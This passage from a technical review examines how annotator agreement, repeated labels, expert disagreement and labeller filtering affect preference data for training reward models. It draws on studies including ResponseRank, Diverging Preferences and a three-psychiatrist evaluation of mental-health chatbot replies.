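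The researchers took the majority label for each pair. A language model drafted a rubric, or list of checkable criteria, to explain the preference. One physician revised the rubric and a second reviewed the changes, and they repeated this until they agreed. The researchers used the rubrics to score answers during reinforcement learning. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, a small model's score rose from 5.2% to 21.2% with the unrevised drafts and to 22.9% with the physicians' versions.

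The researchers used agreement at two stages but didn't test what it contributed at either. They did test the number of questions, trying five values from 1,000 to 20,000 with the total amount of training computation fixed. The score rose with each increase, and most of the gain came before 5,000. Keeping only unanimous pairs would have cut their 7,034 pairs to about 3,900, where losing questions still hurts the score. Better labels might have made up for the loss, but the experiment can't show whether they would have, because it didn't vary the level of agreement.

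Huang and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons in which two experts and two crowd workers labelled each pair. Weighting by agreement had little effect on its own, but the weights combined labels from all four people, so the effect of agreement among the experts alone remains unknown.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used the same dataset to try an alternative to filtering. They keep the disputed comparisons and treat agreement as a sign of how strong each preference is. The method ranks a group of comparisons by agreement and trains the reward model to put their reward gaps in the same order. Suppose the group contains a 4–0 vote with gap $s_1$ and a 3–1 vote with gap $s_2$, both measured in favour of the majority's choice. Training maximises

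$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

The first factor is highest when $s_1$ is well above both $s_2$ and zero, so it rewards the model for giving the unanimous comparison the larger gap. The second factor is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability for the 3–1 vote. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

In tests with simulated response times instead of votes, Kaufmann and colleagues' method needed only 61–83% as much data as the Bradley-Terry model to reach the same performance. They also report gains in language modelling with agreement as the signal. The method uses information that filtering for agreement would discard, but it treats a split between experts as a weak preference. If the experts split because they didn't know the situation, the method will underestimate the difference in quality between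 the two responses.

Specialists have helped to select comparisons for test sets based on agreement between annotators. One such test set is *Omni-Reward*, for which Jin and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701 among the doctoral students who annotated it. Selecting comparisons this way can make a test more trustworthy, but that doesn't show whether it would improve training.

### One label on 3,000 comparisons or three on 1,000

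A project that can afford 3,000 labels could label 3,000 comparisons once or 1,000 comparisons three times. The calculation below assumes that every comparison has a correct answer, that each labeller has an 84% chance of being right on each comparison, that mistakes are independent, and that extra comparisons cost nothing beyond their labels. Under these assumptions, two labellers would agree 73% of the time.

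| Plan | Comparisons used | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Equivalent error-free comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 3,000 | 2,520 | 480 | 1,387 |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 931 | 69 | 744 |
| Unanimous three only | 597 | 593 | 4 | 581 |

The last column roughly measures how much the reward model can learn. A wrong label pushes rewards in the opposite direction from a correct label on a similar comparison, so the average push from labels that are 84% accurate is 68% as strong as from perfect labels (0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68). The random variation between comparisons stays about the same, so 100 of these comparisons give about as clear a signal as 46 error-free ones (0.68² ≈ 0.46).

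By this measure, labelling 3,000 comparisons once is worth nearly twice as much as labelling 1,000 three times and taking the majority, and more than twice as much as keeping only the unanimous ones. Keeping only unanimous comparisons removes almost every wrong label, but the developers pay for 3,000 labels and train on 597 comparisons. It would also enlarge the reward gaps, so the developers would have to adjust the penalty in the final stage of training.

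Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, studied the same choice for classifiers, models that sort items into categories. Their method starts with a model trained on the raw labels and estimates each labeller's reliability from how often they agree with the model. It then retrains the model, weighting each possible answer by its probability of being correct. For a total of $N$ labels, with $r$ labels on each item, they prove an upper limit on the model's extra error, compared with the best model of its kind. The limit is proportional to

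$$\frac{\sqrt{r}}{1 - 2\beta} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where β is the average probability that the method gives to the wrong answer. More labels per item reduce β, but they also increase $\sqrt{r}$, because the same budget covers fewer items.

With one label per item and many labels in total, β is at most 2ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the labellers' error rate. If the labellers are right 84% of the time, ρ is 0.16, β is 0.27 and the first fraction is 2.16. With three labels per item, β falls to 0.12, but the fraction rises to 2.26. The table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities. Lower numbers are better.

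| Reliability of each labeller | One label per item | Three labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 4.73 | 3.77 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| 84% | 2.16 | 2.26 |
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 |

Khetan and colleagues put the threshold at 82.5%. Above it, one label per item gives the lowest limit.

At 84% reliability, the choice is close by this standard. If labellers instead know some answers and guess the rest, the same 73% agreement can mean a reliability of only 73%, and at that level three labels do better in the table. But the formula overstates the benefit of repeats in that case, because it assumes that a labeller is equally reliable on every item.

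The limit is also a cautious guarantee, not a prediction. For ten labellers and 95% confidence, the proof requires nearly 400,000 labels, far more than 3,000. In experiments by Khetan and colleagues, single labels were best even when the labellers were much less reliable than the threshold.

They tested this on three image datasets. For CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, they simulated labellers of whom about one in five was always right and the rest guessed. For ImageNet, they fixed the budget at 1.2 million simulated labels and varied the number per image from one to nine. For MS-COCO, they used real labels from crowd workers. In all three, their method worked best when as many images as possible had one label each.

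Whether collecting several labels per item improves the model depends partly on the method. With a Dawid-Skene-style procedure on CIFAR-10, going from one label per image to five improved the model, because that procedure can't estimate labellers' reliability from single labels. A project that relies on single preference labels should therefore record who gave each one and use a method such as RE-PO, which also compares labellers with the model. The image experiments don't show how well this approach works for preferences, but Nie and colleagues' results with single random labels give it some support.

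### When repeated labels are worth the cost

The calculation changes if comparisons are expensive to prepare. If preparing one costs as much as $c$ labels, a project pays $c + 1$ for a comparison with one label and $c + 3$ for a comparison with three. With labellers who are right 84% of the time, three labels are better value by the rough measure from the 3,000-label example once $c$ is above about 2.3. A pair of chatbot answers costs almost nothing to generate, so $c$ is well below that, but it might be higher for a pair of long robot trials.

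High expert pay alone doesn't justify labeling the same comparison more than once. *Multimodal RewardBench* paid its annotators, including specialists in 30 academic subjects, $250 an hour. If an expert at that rate took ten minutes to judge a comparison, each label would cost about $42. Collecting three labels per comparison would then be more useful than having experts judge new ones only if each comparison cost more than about $95 to prepare.

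Sometimes a project can't get more comparisons at a reasonable price. It might have only 1,000 suitable pairs about a rare disease. One label per pair would be worth about 462 error-free comparisons, and the majority vote of three labels per pair would be worth about 744. The extra 2,000 labels would add more if they were on new pairs, but they still help when no new pairs are available.

A second judgement can also come from a reward model. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, Liu and colleagues used reward models to decide which recorded preferences to keep and which to reverse, then asked people to check the results. The people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. When a single older reward model did the filtering, they agreed with 69% and 57% respectively. A model can check labels cheaply, but a weak one can reverse almost as many correct labels as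 wrong ones.

Repeated labels are also useful when a project knows nothing about its labellers, but only some comparisons need them. With 3,000 labels, the project could label 200 comparisons three times and another 2,400 once. The repeated labels would show how often two labellers agree, to within a few percentage points, and the project would still cover 2,600 comparisons. If agreement were very low, it could change the instructions or the labellers before spending the rest of the budget.

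Even this much overlap is impossible when users of a chatbot label answers to their own questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users often know best what they wanted, but have no incentive to choose carefully. Their solution is to generate the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, will choose it with probability

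$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

When μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and a user who clicks at random picks it 50%. The method estimates each user's attentiveness, η, from their history and keeps only the labels of attentive users. Cai and Li report that this improves the training data.

Judging a user's attentiveness by how often they pick the stronger model takes a fairly long history, because that share has a standard error of about 11 percentage points after 20 labels and 5 after 100. The project also has to know μ, the rate at which a fully attentive user picks the stronger model. A user who picks it 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly clicking at random with μ at 1. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone. Under that assumption, an attentive user whose questions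 suit the weaker model will look careless. They suggest grouping users or taking their questions into account to reduce this problem.

Repeated labels are easiest to justify for test sets, where wrong labels limit even a perfect reward model's score. If labels are right 84% of the time, a model that is right 80% of the time will score only about 70%. With enough comparisons, the test would still rank models correctly, but a project that doesn't know how accurate its labels are can't tell whether a score of 70% is due to a poor model or poor labels. Repeated labels provide an estimate of that accuracy, and using the majority of three raises a perfect model's score from 84% to 93%. They also help developers who review a model's mistakes individually to see which are really mistakes in the labels. Adding two labels to each of 500 test comparisons takes 1,000 labels, which the project can reuse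 for every reward model it trains.

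## When disagreement is informative and agreement is wrong

A majority vote corrects a label only if the outvoted experts made a mistake. Experts also disagree because two outputs are about equally good or because they want different things from an answer, and in those cases a majority vote removes information. Experts can also all make the same mistake, which is harder to notice because the label is unanimous.

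### Four causes of disagreement

A slip is a mistake that the labeller would correct on a second look. Ghafouri and colleagues found a likely slip in PRISM. A chatbot had merely repeated the user's message, and the same person scored this reply 1 out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on another.

Labellers also disagree because some of them lack the knowledge to judge. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override the boron controls in a nuclear reactor, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical terms. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording, but also point out that people rating such material may not know enough to assess the danger.

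In a near-tie, the labellers understand both outputs and find them about equally good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three chatbot replies as acceptable or not, instead of picking the best. Three people judged the replies to each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), two or more of the replies were each acceptable to at least two people, and for 23 prompts, two or more were acceptable to all three. A forced choice would still have produced a winner every time. People can prefer one acceptable reply to another, so not all of these cases are near-ties, but a split vote between two replies that everyone accepts probably matters little.

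The fourth cause of disagreement is that labellers have different standards. A user in the MultiPref dataset asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. A labeller who wants thorough advice and one who wants a quick reply can read both answers carefully and still choose differently.

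A 3–2 vote looks the same in all four cases, but extra labels don't help equally.

| Cause | If the same person answers again | What more labels do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects the answer | Outvote the mistake |
| Missing knowledge | May change, or repeat the same wrong guess | Help if enough labellers know the answer |
| Near-tie | May change | Show that the vote is close |
| Different standards | Usually repeats the answer | Show how common each standard is |

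Extra labels work best for correcting slips. If each labeller slips 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong only 3% of the time. Extra labels are an inefficient way to make up for missing knowledge. If a third of labellers know the answer and the rest guess at random, a majority of three is right 74% of the time and a majority of fifteen 91% of the time, whereas one label from someone who knows would be enough.

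A project can record a tie when two answers are about equally good, but asking more people won't resolve a disagreement that comes from different standards. A thousand labels might show that 60% of people prefer the short answer about the necklace, but the project would still have to decide whether to serve the majority, serve both groups or set its own style. Training on the vote share doesn't avoid this decision, because it only shrinks the reward gap between the two answers.

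### What people disagree about in chatbot data

*Diverging Preferences* measures how common each kind of disagreement is in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Agreement between annotators was low, with weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 respectively. The paper counts a pair as contested if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, and these disagreements are hard to explain as near-ties.

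The researchers read samples of contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes: unclear requests, response style, refusals and errors. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
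| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: limits of the system's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: one response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. That is plausible for general chat, but their method favours this conclusion. They excluded pairs on which every annotator had at most a slight preference, which removed most near-ties. They also inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, where a difference in length is much easier to see than a false claim. In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user asks about an algorithm for finding a generator of a group in number theory, and one response offers the sieve of Eratosthenes,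 which finds prime numbers. An annotator or researcher who doesn't know the mathematics could easily miss that error. Missing knowledge might therefore explain a larger share of the disagreements in a dataset of specialist questions.

### How reward models score contested pairs

A reward model that detected contested pairs could give the two responses in each pair similar rewards. The researchers tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One of their models, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, predicted each response's score on the five-point scale. The table shows the average difference between its predictions for the two responses in a pair.

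| Annotators' preferences | Average gap between predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Agreed that one response was better | 1.57 |
| Contested | 1.22 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |

The gap is the absolute difference between two responses' scores, so it can't average out to zero even for ties. But the model's average gap for the most strongly contested pairs was 85% as large as for the clear cases. A policy trained on these scores would have almost as much incentive to adopt one side's preference as to avoid a response that everyone disliked.

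A small reward gap does not identify contested pairs either. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

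Models that predict a spread of opinion did better. One predicts how likely annotators are to give a response each score from 1 to 5, then multiplies the chances of a 1 and a 5, so the result is high only when both are likely. This model reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Another predicts a mean and a variance, and reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. It picked the preferred response about as accurately as the standard models. These results are too weak to justify dropping pairs automatically, but such a model could help a project choose which pairs to send to more labellers.

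Replacing people with a language model judge would hide their disagreement. The judge in the study picked a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs, about as often as in pairs on which people agreed (73%). When annotators disagreed over whether a response that complied with a request was better than one that refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

### Three psychiatrists, 360 replies

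The annotators in those datasets mostly judged everyday requests. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked whether specialists agree more in their own field. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with symptoms of varying severity, some direct and some veiled, and had four language models reply to each. Three certified psychiatrists practised with the scales and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session. Each then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

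The table gives the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies. The researchers count anything below 0.40 as poor.

| Factor | One psychiatrist's scores | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
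| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, though the study's own figures show slightly more disagreement about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their average by 0.602 points for those replies, 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, and 0.461 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The differences are modest. If two psychiatrists give the same score and the third differs by one point, the average deviation is already 0.44.

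The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards and concluded that the experts had applied different but coherent clinical frameworks. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally accepted it if it couldn't. Expert B wanted replies that would keep people engaged and lead them to seek help, so a safe but cold reply counted as a failure. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see, and wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

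This explains the result for boundaries. Few replies contained the reminder that Expert C wanted, and C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4. Averaging the two scores for those 163 replies gives a 3, which neither expert chose.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion could resolve such differences. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and longer training might only teach them to conform. There may also be no correct answer for discussion to reveal. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Agreement would still require someone to give up a defensible clinical position.

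Part of the disagreement over boundaries could be settled, though. A project could ask separately whether a reply says that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help, and the experts would probably agree on both. The remaining question for the psychiatrists would be whether every reply *should* contain the reminder, which is a choice of standard.

The low correlations also overstate how often the experts would disagree in RLHF. They count differences in strictness as disagreement, but strictness cancels out when one person compares two replies. On the boundaries factor, C would call most pairs a tie. The researchers interpret Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 on this factor as evidence that when one rater scored high, others scored low, but a constant difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. If A gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2, alpha would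 be about −1, though neither ranked any reply above another.

Comparisons create a different problem for C, because a tie between two inadequate replies looks the same as a tie between two good ones. The reward model would therefore learn almost nothing about the missing reminder unless some replies included it.

Each framework was held by only one of the three experts. The experts explained their reasoning after scoring, and nobody scored the same reply twice, so on most factors the researchers can't distinguish a consistent philosophy from ordinary inconsistency. They describe their result as an existence proof that needs replication. They suggest asking experts to state their framework before they start and storing it with their scores. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its work.

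### When experts share a mistake

Experts who attended the same school or read the same briefing can have the same gap in their knowledge. Experts who are all unfamiliar with a case may rely on the same visible clue, such as which answer sounds more confident. In either situation, their labels can agree and still be wrong.

Suppose three doctors independently label 1,000 pairs of medical answers. On 900 ordinary pairs, each doctor is right 90% of the time. On the other 100, the better answer warns about a rare drug interaction that none of them learned about. Each doctor thinks the warning is a mistake and chooses the worse answer 90% of the time. The project keeps only unanimous labels.

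| | 900 ordinary pairs | 100 pairs in the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 656 | 0 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 1 | 73 |
| Split, so dropped | 243 | 27 |

The filter keeps 730 labels, of which 74 are wrong. The overall error rate falls from 18% with one doctor's labels to 10% with the filter. But almost all the remaining errors are about the drug interaction, where the share of wrong labels rises from 90% to 99.9%. The reward gap in favour of the worse answer triples, from 2.2 to 6.6.

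The project team couldn't detect the blind spot from the agreement figures, because any two doctors agree on 82% of pairs both inside and outside it. If the team assumed that the doctors' mistakes were independent, it would estimate that each doctor was right 90% of the time and expect about one unanimous mistake in the whole set. Asking the doctors to label the pairs again wouldn't help either, because each would probably make the same mistakes.

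Adding more doctors with the same training hardly changes the result. Even if five must agree, 10% of the surviving labels are still wrong. Replacing one of the original three with a doctor who knows about the interaction and is right 90% of the time on all the pairs reduces the wrong labels to about 9 out of 666. The panel also now splits on 91 of the 100 blind-spot pairs, so an adjudicator can investigate them. A project choosing a panel can therefore gain more from including a doctor with a different background than from adding another with the same training.

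Experts are most likely to keep their blind spots in fields where they rarely find out whether they were right. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that clinical judgment predicts suicide only slightly better than chance. In such a field, unanimous experts may still be wrong about a patient's risk. Even in simpler tasks, higher agreement doesn't always mean better quality. In the late training rounds of Metcalf and colleagues' experiment, agreement rose but the policies fell behind.

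### Removing inconsistent labellers

A project might try to protect itself by removing people whose labels seem erratic. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect on PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. Three language models first sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, the researchers then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the person's scores}}$$

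A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The researchers treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. They repeatedly drew groups of five people, counted a request as harmful if most of the group scored it above 50, and compared the verdicts with and without the less consistent people. Removing those people changed the verdict for 18.6% of requests.

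People with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Removing the less consistent people therefore makes the panel stricter, and a request with an average score just under 50 can then be labeled harmful even though nobody changed their score.

The flips would be corrections if the people removed had answered carelessly, and some answers do look careless. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and 6 to a request for a more graphic account of abuse lasting several days. Among pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

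But the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Someone who scores every request about animal cruelty at 80 has no variance within that theme. Someone who scores a mild request at 20 and a graphic one at 90 has a lot, but may be judging more carefully. The filter can therefore remove people who pay attention to details and keep those who react to the topic. That could also explain part of the link with strictness, if people who judge by topic tend to treat everything on a sensitive subject as harmful.

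The appendix gives another reason for caution. Verdicts differed from the full group's for 17 requests when only the more consistent half took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The comparison doesn't show which verdicts are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

On this evidence, the flips change whose view counts, and some may also correct errors. A better test would have people score the same requests twice to identify who is unreliable, then ask specialists to review the flipped cases that depend on a fact, such as whether a set of instructions would damage a reactor.

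### What the labels are for

Whether the flips improve the labels also depends on why the project asks people for them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for labels.

When labels are an *extension* of the designers' judgement, annotators apply the designers' standard to cases the designers have no time to judge. The designers can overrule any label that doesn't match what they want. When labels are *evidence*, they give the designers a reason to believe something they might not have believed otherwise, either about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a phrase offensive.

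With *authority*, labels count because of who gives them. The paper compares the annotators to a small legislature whose decisions give the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree. A single annotator doesn't have this authority, but a group might if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the designers consent to be bound by it. The group could have authority even though the company pays it and writes its questions, since governments also set up the independent agencies that supervise them. But a panel chosen for its expertise wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't represent the public.

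The same 4–1 vote for output A has a different meaning in each role.

| Role of the labels | What a 4–1 vote suggests | What to do with the dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Four people read the designers' standard the same way | Ask the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | A is probably right, if mistakes are independent | Check it, or treat it as a likely error |
| Evidence about a community's views | Most people prefer A, but a minority doesn't | Keep it as part of the result |
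| Authority | A wins, if the group decides by majority | Respect the decision and keep the dissenter on the panel |

In the PluriHarms case, designers who want a strict standard could count the flips as corrections under the extension model. If the labels are evidence about real-world harm, the flips are corrections only when the stricter people predict harm better. If the aim is to learn what the public thinks, removing permissive people biases the result, and under the authority model it takes away their vote.

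The paper warns against combining roles that conflict. A company can't claim that its labellers speak for the public and also dismiss the labellers who disagree with its staff. Unclear instructions can combine roles by accident. InstructGPT's labellers had to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but this wording alone doesn't tell them whether to apply OpenAI's policy, the community's standards or their own. The paper suggests that such ambiguity may partly explain the low agreement in many projects. If it does, the project should clarify its instructions before filtering the labels.

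### Where filtering remains sound

These objections don't apply to filtering where a correct answer exists. If two answers give different doses of a drug and only one is safe, a label preferring the unsafe dose doesn't represent a minority's values, and discarding it protects patients. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* likewise accepts agreement between annotators as a suitable check when they report facts or apply the designers' standard. The dispute is over how many comparisons are of this kind.

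Even on factual questions, agreement indicates accuracy only if the experts are right more often than not and their mistakes are largely independent. A project shouldn't assume this, because the psychiatrists' scores for correctness had an intraclass correlation of only 0.204. These scores measured how well a reply matched the clinical evidence, so they should have depended less on personal philosophy than the scores for boundaries did. The replies may have been similar in quality, which lowers the correlation even when experts nearly agree, or the experts may have differed in strictness or knowledge. A project would need some comparisons with known answers to find out whether the labels its filter kept were accurate.

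Many comparisons also mix facts with standards. One reply to a worried patient may give the right dose in a cold tone, while another gives the wrong dose kindly. A single vote on which is better can't show whether a dissenter missed the wrong dose or cared more about the tone. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends collecting such judgements separately and treating each according to its role. The project could then filter the dose labels by expert agreement and let its designers or the patients set the standard for tone. Someone must still decide how much each judgement should count in the final reward, which the paper leaves open.
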